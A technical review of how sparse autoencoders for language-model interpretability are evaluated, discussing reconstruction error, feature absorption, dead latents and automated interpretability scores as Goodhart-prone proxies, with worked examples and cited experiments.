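Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso based their score on a symptom of feature mixing that they could measure without it. A latent's projection onto a typical input should be close to zero if the latent holds one feature, because that feature is usually absent, and larger if it mixes many, because some of them are usually present.

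1. Subtract the decoder's offset from each activation in a batch and project the result onto every latent's decoder direction.
2. Sort all the projections in the batch from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position n times the batch size, where n is well above any plausible L0. About half the number of latents works best.
4. Repeat for SAEs trained at different values of L0 and look for the lowest value.

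In the 50-feature experiment, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The score rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents, and performance across more than 100 of these tasks peaked at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimated that the right L0 was 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

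This evidence is weaker than the toy results because it only shows that two proxies agree. The score is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high, since it sometimes stays nearly flat above the right value. There may not be a single right L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2b seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that some fired too rarely and others too often.

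The right L0 probably also depends on dictionary size. In SynthSAEBench-16k, an L0 of 25 suited most SAEs although the true L0 is 34, presumably because the dictionary is too small to cover all the features. The estimate of 200 to 250 therefore may not hold for an SAE with many more latents.

### Wrong features at the right L0

An SAE with the correct L0 can still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true values. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity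 above 0.8.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance and would sit at practically the same point on a frontier plot. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test is hard because it has 32 features per dimension, compared with about 21 in SynthSAEBench-16k and 0.5 in the 50-feature experiment. Strong overlap gives an SAE many ways to build the same activation from the wrong parts. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that recovery was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to TopK's strict limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

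They also tested how much reconstruction on a real model depends on learned directions. A JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2b with an L0 of 160 explained 85% of the variance. When they fixed its decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest, it still explained 58%. When they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more, it explained 79%. The 79% is weaker evidence against the SAE than it seems, because a direction within that limit can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with something the SAE has learned.

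*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, SAEs on transformers with random weights reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs on trained transformers. A high reconstruction score may therefore mostly reflect how easy the activations are to compress, rather than what the model has learned.

Reconstruction error can also stop improving long before the dictionary does. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs on a small transformer trained for modular arithmetic reached their final reconstruction loss by epoch 20, when dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs. Agreement between seeds does not prove that a dictionary is correct, but if two dictionaries disagree, at most one can match the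 features the model uses.

### Matching Pursuit and superposition noise

A Matching Pursuit SAE encodes an input in k steps, starting with a residual r equal to the whole input. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction w has the largest dot product with r and subtracts the part of r along w. If w has length one, this lowers the squared error by (w·r)². *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that other SAEs don't guarantee such steady improvement. But each matching pursuit step lowers the error whether or not the chosen latent's feature is present in the input.

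Suppose three features lie in one plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the SAE has learned all three correctly. If the first two features are active, the input is (1, 1). The third latent has the largest dot product with this input, so Matching Pursuit picks it first, and the error drops to practically zero in one step. The only latent that fires is therefore the one for the third feature, which is absent. Overlaps in a realistic dictionary are much smaller, but with thousands of latents available, one of them will often fit the error left by those already picked.

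Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench-16k at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had poor F1 and MCC. Matryoshka had the best F1 and MCC but reconstructed poorly.

To find the cause, they kept L0 at 25 and placed the same number of features in smaller and smaller spaces, from 1,536 dimensions down to 256. This raised the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor from about 0.1 to about 0.25. As the overlap grew, the other four types explained less variance, as expected for a harder problem. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its F1 and MCC fell. It used the accidental overlap between features (superposition noise) to improve its reconstruction.

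Results on a real model are similar. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, at L0s of about 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at both levels. But they did clearly worse at sparse probing and showed more absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin describes this as an informal comparison of a few SAEs.

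Matching Pursuit does have a serious motivation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) argues that real models contain hierarchical, nonlinear and multi-dimensional features that ordinary SAEs are not built to find. SynthSAEBench contains no nonlinear or multi-dimensional features, so it can't reward an SAE for capturing them. Some of Matching Pursuit's extra reconstruction on Gemma-2-2b could come from these features. But the benchmark shows that an expressive encoder can make the same gain when they are absent, so anyone who searches for encoders by reconstruction alone, including an AI agent, will tend to select both for capturing such features and for improving reconstruction without them.

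### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

Squared error treats all directions alike, but a language model is more sensitive to some than to others. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, and also raised the loss more. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that lowering reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful.

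Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the gap in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, but the alarming interpretation of it has mostly not held up. They traced much of the gap to the random errors Gurnee used for comparison, which were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and scaled it to the size of the SAE's error. These disturbances generally changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's error did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why.

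SAE errors are systematic, even if they do no more damage than other realistic errors of the same size. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) shows that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also reconstructed activations poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones.

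One possible remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim tested these "end-to-end" SAEs, which kept the predictions close to the originals despite large squared errors in the reconstructed activations. But pushing activations along the end-to-end SAEs' latent directions did not change the model's output more than pushing them along those of ordinary SAEs. For the simplest end-to-end version, at an L0 of about 30, it changed the output less. Replacing squared error with a measure of the model's behavior therefore does not ensure that the latents match directions the model relies on.

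### The case for reconstruction error

Reconstruction error barely fluctuates, an advantage no other metric has matched. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that none of the other quality scores in SAEBench separated SAEs as clearly and stably as MSE. Researchers testing a small change to a training method can therefore use reconstruction error to detect small differences from a single run.

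The reconstruction error also tracks quality in many ordinary comparisons. Freezing the decoder at random directions cut variance explained from 85% to 58%, so a very bad dictionary scores worse. In the toy experiments with little overlap, minimizing the error at the true L0 produced exactly the right features.

Work on the frontier has also improved SAE training. Gao and colleagues used reconstruction to guide the scaling of SAEs and developed an extra loss term that revives dead latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this term for JumpReLU SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, it modestly improved variance explained, MCC and F1 at every L0. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE trained with Anthropic's JumpReLU method settled near the true L0 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

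Reviving a dead latent gives the SAE more usable capacity, which improves both reconstruction and feature recovery. A lower L0 or a more flexible encoder can improve an SAE's position on the frontier without this benefit. Reconstruction error is therefore most useful for comparing SAEs of the same type at an L0 that is not too low. A gain from a new type of encoder needs confirmation from a different metric.

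### Extremal or causal?

In the toy models, hedging looks like extremal Goodhart. At the true L0 of 2, the correct dictionary has the lowest error, but at an L0 of 1.8, a mixed dictionary already has lower error. This is the change of regime that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, with the true L0 as the threshold. Training a new SAE at a higher L0 removes the failure.

There is also support for classifying the failure as causal. If the right L0 for a layer of Gemma-2-2b is 200 or more and most published SAEs stay below 100, the misleading range is where people normally work, and the failure counts as causal under the labeling rule.

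Three of the four SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed at exactly the true L0, which counts against a purely extremal account. Their features overlapped so much that reconstruction error could not separate good dictionaries from bad ones at any point they tested, which makes it closer to an invalid score than to a good score pushed too far. Reconstruction error is therefore informative down to the true L0 only when features overlap little. In that case, extremal is the better label for hedging, since it points to the remedy that works, raising L0. For comparisons among published SAEs with a low L0, the causal label may describe current practice better.

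The gain from Matching Pursuit is more clearly causal. It appeared across five seeds, so luck does not explain it. It also appeared at L0 values below and above the 34 features in an average sample, so choosing a better L0 does not remove it. In the experiment with different dimensions, more overlap raised variance explained and lowered both measures of the goal, which is strong evidence that variance explained can increase through a route that bypasses the goal.

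One could still call this failure extremal, on the view that reconstruction was a fair guide among simple encoders and stopped being one when researchers made encoders too flexible. Garrabrant's selection test could help decide between the extremal and causal labels, but it would require ordinary SAEs that reconstruct as well as Matching Pursuit at the same L0, and there may not be any. A more practical test would be to run Matching Pursuit on a dictionary fixed to the true features of SynthSAEBench. If latents for absent features still fire and lower the error, as in the example with three features in a plane, the encoder can raise the score without any change to the dictionary, and the causal label is correct.

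## Absorbed and dead latents

Matching Pursuit SAEs improve their reconstruction by firing latents for features that are absent. An SAE can also improve its tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction by not firing a latent for a feature that is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this failure absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "snake" implies "starts with S".

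### How absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a unit vector p and "snake" by a perpendicular unit vector c. Every "snake" token carries p + c, and every other S-word carries only p. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs all of these tokens perfectly, but both latents must fire on "snake". If the "snake" latent instead writes p + c by itself, the S latent can stay off on that token. The table assumes that 10% of S-words are "snake".

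| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents firing on "snake" | S and "snake" | "snake" only |
| Latents firing on other S-words | S | S |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean L0 on S-words | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Recall of the S latent | 100% | 90% |

A frontier plot ranks the absorbing SAE higher because it has the same error at a lower L0. The failure is also hard to notice, because a researcher who inspects the texts on which the S latent fires will find only S-words and no sign that one is missing.

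Training can reach this solution by small steps. Chanin and colleagues describe the path with a number δ, which runs from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption:

S latent: value ReLU((p − δc)·x), writes p

"snake" latent: value ReLU(c·x), writes c + δp

On a "snake" token, the S latent has the value 1 − δ and the "snake" latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ, so the error stays at zero. The two values sum to 2 − δ, so if "snake" tokens make up a share q of the data, the sparsity term of the loss changes at a rate of −λq as δ grows. This rate is negative for any λ above zero, so even a very weak penalty favors absorption.

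The proof assumes the "snake" latent's direction can grow longer than one, which isn't allowed in many SAEs. If the length is fixed at one, the latent must fire more strongly, and the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum still falls throughout, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still reduce their reconstruction error because it lets another latent fire instead. In a toy model with 12 features, Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2. Their stated probabilities imply that an average input contained about 2.1 features, so the SAE had slightly too few active latents to represent them all separately. If it had enough latents and a high enough L0 to do so, the correct dictionary would have zero error, and absorption could not reduce it further.

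Real absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent usually stayed on but fired at 0.22 when it should have fired at 1.00. The more specific latent always writes the two directions in a fixed ratio, and the general latent's weak firing corrects for this. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature does not always imply the general one. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 on inputs that had both.

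### Detecting absorption with first letters

To measure absorption, researchers must know when a latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, which are known for every token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs.

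One latent in layer 3 detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, ablating it had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the letter information it carried.

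They turned this case into a general measure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 of a probe on these latents by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the letter's probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much every latent contributes to the model's score for the right letter, compared with the average wrong letter.
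4. Count the token as absorbed if the top latent leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate because it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

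They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak repeated the first-letter measurement on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents and found a rate of 1.0% at an L0 of 445 and 12.7% at an L0 of 22.

A low absorption rate can be misleading. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same trends with width and sparsity, except in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50. The main latents in those SAEs fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no latent for the letter at all, which is worse than absorption but isn't counted in the absorption rate. Anyone who selects SAEs for a low absorption rate should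 therefore also check the recall of the main latents.

### Larger dictionaries and the Matryoshka remedy

SAEBench uses a different measure, which works in every layer and includes partial absorption. It adds up how much of the probe's direction the main latents write on a token (M) and how much other latents write (A). When the main latents fall short of the amount in the real activation, the token's score is

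absorption = A / (A + M)

If the S latent contributes 3 units and other latents contribute 1, the score is 0.25. In the benchmark's default settings, every latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts towards A, so accidental overlap between directions probably inflates the score.

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As size increased, loss recovered generally improved, but absorption got worse in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. They trained all sizes on the same amount of data, so the largest SAEs may have needed longer training. But we would expect absorption to increase with size anyway, because a small dictionary has no "snake" latent that could absorb the letter. In the extreme case they describe, an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could give every input its own latent and reconstruct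 it perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used five nested dictionaries, containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

Suppose the S latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "snake" latent only to the largest. On a "snake" token, the four smaller dictionaries can use only the S latent. If it fires, each misses c, for a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, each misses p + c, for a squared error of 2. Absorption now adds 4 to the total error and saves one firing, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty per firing is above 4. This protection depends on where training places the latents. If both first appear in the same dictionary,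 absorption lowers the loss as much as before.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one latent per letter, and BatchTopK SAEs needed three. Matryoshka SAEs explained less of the variance (70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK) and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0 values, the language model's loss was about the same with either reconstruction. A researcher who relied on variance explained would have chosen BatchTopK, despite its much higher absorption rate.

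Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other types above an L0 of 200, and their small inner dictionaries can make hedging worse. However, Matryoshka SAEs led in F1 and MCC on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that their benefit is not limited to spelling.

### Do the measures agree on other concepts?

First letters are a convenient test because it is easy to train a reliable probe for them. The same gaps would matter more in a latent used for safety. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a "deceptive behavior" latent that does not fire for deception on Mondays.

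The best direct comparison of the two measures comes from kubadvorak, who applied both to capitalization (whether a word is capitalized). The projection measure, in a version that requires one latent to dominate, found absorption on 12% of tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation measure found none on 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B. The larger model identified capitalized words with 91% accuracy, so inability to do the task does not explain the ablation result. The SAE may spread capitalization over several latents, with the model not depending on any single one.

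The measures also differed on spelling. When kubadvorak varied the prompts so that the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection rate stayed near 60%. The ablation measure therefore partly reflects how well the model does the task. The capitalization result is weaker evidence because it rests on one concept, one family of SAEs and, for the projection measure, 130 tokens.

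Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, report a related disagreement for a different failure, in which specific concepts such as "apple" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. They derived the sparsity penalty at which this collapse becomes worthwhile and tested the prediction on 50 families of words in Pythia-160M. Their preregistered measure, based on which latents fire, should have given a correlation of −0.6 or lower but gave +0.41, largely because the families differed in size. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on held-out families.

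Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have used "absorption" for at least three questions: whether the dictionary contains a latent for the general concept, whether a specific latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent fails to fire on some inputs where its concept is present. An SAE can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended absorption measurements to families of concepts in GPT-2. Its SAE gives each unit a small subspace instead of a single direction, so one unit can represent, for example, the whole circle formed by the months. It showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs with a matched budget but reconstructed activations less well. The conflict between reducing absorption and reconstructing activations therefore extends beyond spelling, but an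 absorption rate is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### Why absorption is mainly causal

Absorption improves sparsity at a given reconstruction error, which is a proxy for the goal of latents that match the model's features. Chanin and colleagues' proof is a strong reason to call this failure causal. It shows that any positive sparsity penalty rewards absorption, so there is no ordinary range in which a sparser code at equal error is reliably better. Absorption also appeared in every SAE they tested, so luck does not explain it.

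The absorption rate can increase without a change of regime, so its rise from 1.0% to 12.7% as L0 falls need not be extremal Goodhart, even though it looks more like it. Full absorption makes reconstruction somewhat worse when the strengths of two features vary, so training favors it only once the sparsity penalty outweighs the added error. Some pairs of features reach this point under a weak penalty and others only under a strong one. Lowering L0 therefore produces more cases of the same bypass, and widening the dictionary adds more specific latents that can absorb other features.

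The extremal label fits TopK SAEs better, because their training stops rewarding absorption once they have enough latents and firings for every feature. Few SAEs have enough of both, since most open ones seem to have too low an L0, so absorption in current practice is causal under the labeling rule. The remedies also fit this label, as raising L0 reduces absorption while the Matryoshka objective targets the reward for it. In the "snake" example, that objective creates a threshold where there was none, so any absorption that returns above it would be extremal.

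### Why latents die

Absorption makes a latent fire too rarely. A dead latent never or almost never fires, so it takes up space in the dictionary without representing anything. It tends to stay dead because a latent that is always zero receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many of these deaths to the start of training. Let μ be the average activation and w a latent's encoder direction. Before the ReLU, the latent's value is

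w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10 and will practically never fire, while one with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on every input.

How often this happens depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a random initial encoder tested on N inputs, the expected share of latents that never rise above zero is

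share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. The share is close to zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50%. TopK SAEs lose more, because a latent can be positive and still never rank among the top k. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the limit is 99.2%. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death by ReLU and 0.89 with death by TopK.

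This explains why death rates differ so much between models. With identical SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found that almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on the protein model AlphaFold3. They could train SAEs without dead latents on all the language models they tested.

Low L0 is another risk factor for dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Gemini, and the share of dead latents fell from 29% at k = 64 to 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents also took much longer to revive in sparser SAEs.

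Researchers use several fixes:

- Resampling periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.
- Auxiliary losses, such as the one Gao and colleagues developed, train the dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave, which gives them a gradient. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it cut dead latents from 29% to 0.4% at k = 64 and from 14% to 2% at k = 128.
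- Mean-centering subtracts μ from the activations before training. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, it reduced dead latents at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost none on the protein model ESM3. The auxiliary loss could not bring the worst models below 75%.

### Lowering the dead count without learning anything

A latent counts as dead if it doesn't fire within a set window of tokens, so the number of dead latents depends on the length of that window. A feature that appears on one token in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million tokens, so a good latent for it may look dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the dead count rise at an L0 of 15 on SynthSAEBench, especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still fired, but far less often than the window required. A longer window would have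 lowered the count without changing the SAE.

A method could also lower the dead-latent count without adding any new features to the dictionary. Suppose it copies a live "dog" latent into a dead slot and adjusts the two encoders so that each fires on about half of the dogs. The dead count falls by one while reconstruction error and L0 stay the same, but each "dog" latent now has about half the recall of the original. With a ReLU SAE, both copies can instead fire on every dog at half strength, which leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged. The copy would not raise MCC.

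Latents that fire on every input also never count as dead, but their firing carries no information about the input. Simon and colleagues found many of them at initialization when μ was large. A histogram of firing rates would reveal them, and high similarity between decoder directions would reveal most duplicate latents.

The usual fixes for dead latents seem to help SAEs recover real features. The auxiliary loss improved MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that at least some revived latents match real features. On ESM3, a mean-centered SAE recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary SAE with four times as many latents.

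SAEBench calculates its automated interpretability score on 1,000 latents that are not dead, so a method could score higher by letting the hardest-to-describe latents die.

Dead latents result from training that gets stuck. They waste capacity that could reduce reconstruction error, so they usually worsen the SAE's main score and are not themselves a Goodhart failure. A Goodhart failure becomes possible when researchers make a low dead count the target. "Causal" is a more accurate label for this failure than "extremal", because copying live latents lowers the count just as well when 72% of latents are dead as when 1% are. The case for "extremal" is that a fall from 72% to 5% frees most of the dictionary, while a fall from 1% to zero is weak evidence of quality. None of these experiments rewarded a low dead count alone, so they don't show whether training would copy latents to achieve it.

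## Automated interpretability scores

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have few dead latents, yet consist of latents that nobody can make sense of. Checking this by hand would mean reading texts for tens of thousands of latents, so researchers leave the reading to language models:

1. Run the model and its SAE on a large body of text and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some of the texts on which a latent fires, and ask for a short description of what they share.
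3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, along with new texts, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the real firings. The average over a sample of latents is the SAE's automated interpretability score.

None of these steps involves what the latent does to the model's output.

### From simulation to detection

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for single neurons, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. A judge simulated each neuron by predicting how strongly it fired on every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real values. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these as "not very interesting" in its summary of the work. It also noted that the method leaves out a neuron's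 effect on the model. For example, the description "fires on periods" would perfectly predict a neuron's firing whether the neuron makes the model capitalize the next word or helps count sentences.

Simulation is expensive because the judge must assess every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) proposed several cheaper tests, two of which became common. In detection, the judge reads a text and answers whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge answers whether they are the ones on which the latent fires. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $600 to $700 with either test and at least $3,600 with simulation. Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59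 with detection scores.

SAEBench uses detection, in which the judge labels 14 texts for each latent: ten random ones, two on which the latent fires most strongly, and two sampled from its other firings, with stronger ones more likely to be picked. The score is the share of correct labels, so a judge that always answers "no" gets 10/14, or 71%. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports using the same pipeline, but with two random texts and ten sampled in favor of stronger firings. That may be a mistake, but a judge could get 86% on that mix by always answering "yes". Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same mix of texts.

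### A vague description with a high score

In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, illustrated the main weakness of these tests with a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but testing it on random texts rarely exposes the mistake.

For example, suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a sample of text. The latent fires only on the 100 occurrences that follow a negation, with a value of 20. It also fires 300 times on unrelated words, with a value of 1. An explainer that sees mostly strong firings describes the latent as "the word 'stop'". As a predictor of the latent's firing, this description has a precision of 10% (100/1,000) and a recall of 25% (100/400).

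Now apply the SAEBench test. The judge rejects the ten random texts, assuming none happens to contain "stop", and accepts the two with the strongest firings. Each weighted text shows "stop" with probability 2,000/2,300, or 87%, because the strong firings add up to 2,000 and the weak ones to 300. The expected score is (10 + 2 + 1.74)/14, or 98%. Other choices of test texts give very different results for the same latent and description:

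| Texts without firing | Texts with firing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Strongest and weighted | 98% |
| Random | Even sample of all firings | 79% |
| Other uses of "stop" | Strongest and weighted | 27% |
| Other uses of "stop" | Even sample of all firings | 7% |

Experiments support both parts of this example. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only a latent's strongest firings were better at ruling out texts on which the latent did not fire, but missed many weak firings. A test restricted to strong firings would not reveal these misses. EleutherAI asked a language model to write new texts from the descriptions, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, the latent did not fire on the new texts. This could also happen if the model was bad at writing such texts, so it does not prove that the descriptions were wrong.

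*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to choices in the pipeline. The text sample also determines which latents can be scored. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of an SAE's 131,000 latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and that this share depended on passage length. Chance variation between repeated runs on one SAE is small by comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.004 around a score of 0.839 in Chanin's tests.

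### Describing an untrained transformer

If the score measured what a model has learned, it should drop when the model has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

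- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same randomized model, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that "dog" looks different to the model each time

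For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing. On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference for one-layer transformers. The score therefore separates trained from random models in some cases, but the difference shrinks as models grow, and large models are the ones researchers most want to understand.

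Heap and colleagues suggest that random models inherit structure from the text. Any one word is rare, so the input is already a sparse combination of many parts. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + new noise

which is still a sparse combination of the same parts, with new directions. An SAE can recover latents for individual words from it even though W contains nothing learned. Their toy experiments also suggest that random networks may make their inputs look sparser than before. They leave open which effect matters more.

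A random network's activations still carry information about the input word, so a latent for "dog" correctly detects something in them. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be faithfully interpreting this simple computation. The descriptions may therefore be right, but it is a mistake to treat a high score as evidence of learned features.

In randomized models, each latent tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. Researchers can measure this spread, but the automated interpretability score does not include it.

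### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used two versions from their reconstruction test, one with random decoder directions and one with nearly random ones, and added a third with random encoder directions. In the third, chance determines which inputs each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder.

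For each SAE, 200 latents were scored, each on 50 texts where it fired and 50 where it did not. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with decoder directions close to random scored 0.88. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

These results make more sense given that the score depends only on when each latent fires. Training could still adjust this in both versions with a restricted decoder. When what the latents responded to was set at random, the score fell sharply. The score can therefore be used to detect latents that fire incoherently, but not to determine whether a latent writes a meaningful direction into the model.

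Korznikov and colleagues ran two other tests that might fill this gap, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing used either one or five latents per concept. Causal editing copied latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The table gives averages over three seeds.

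| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

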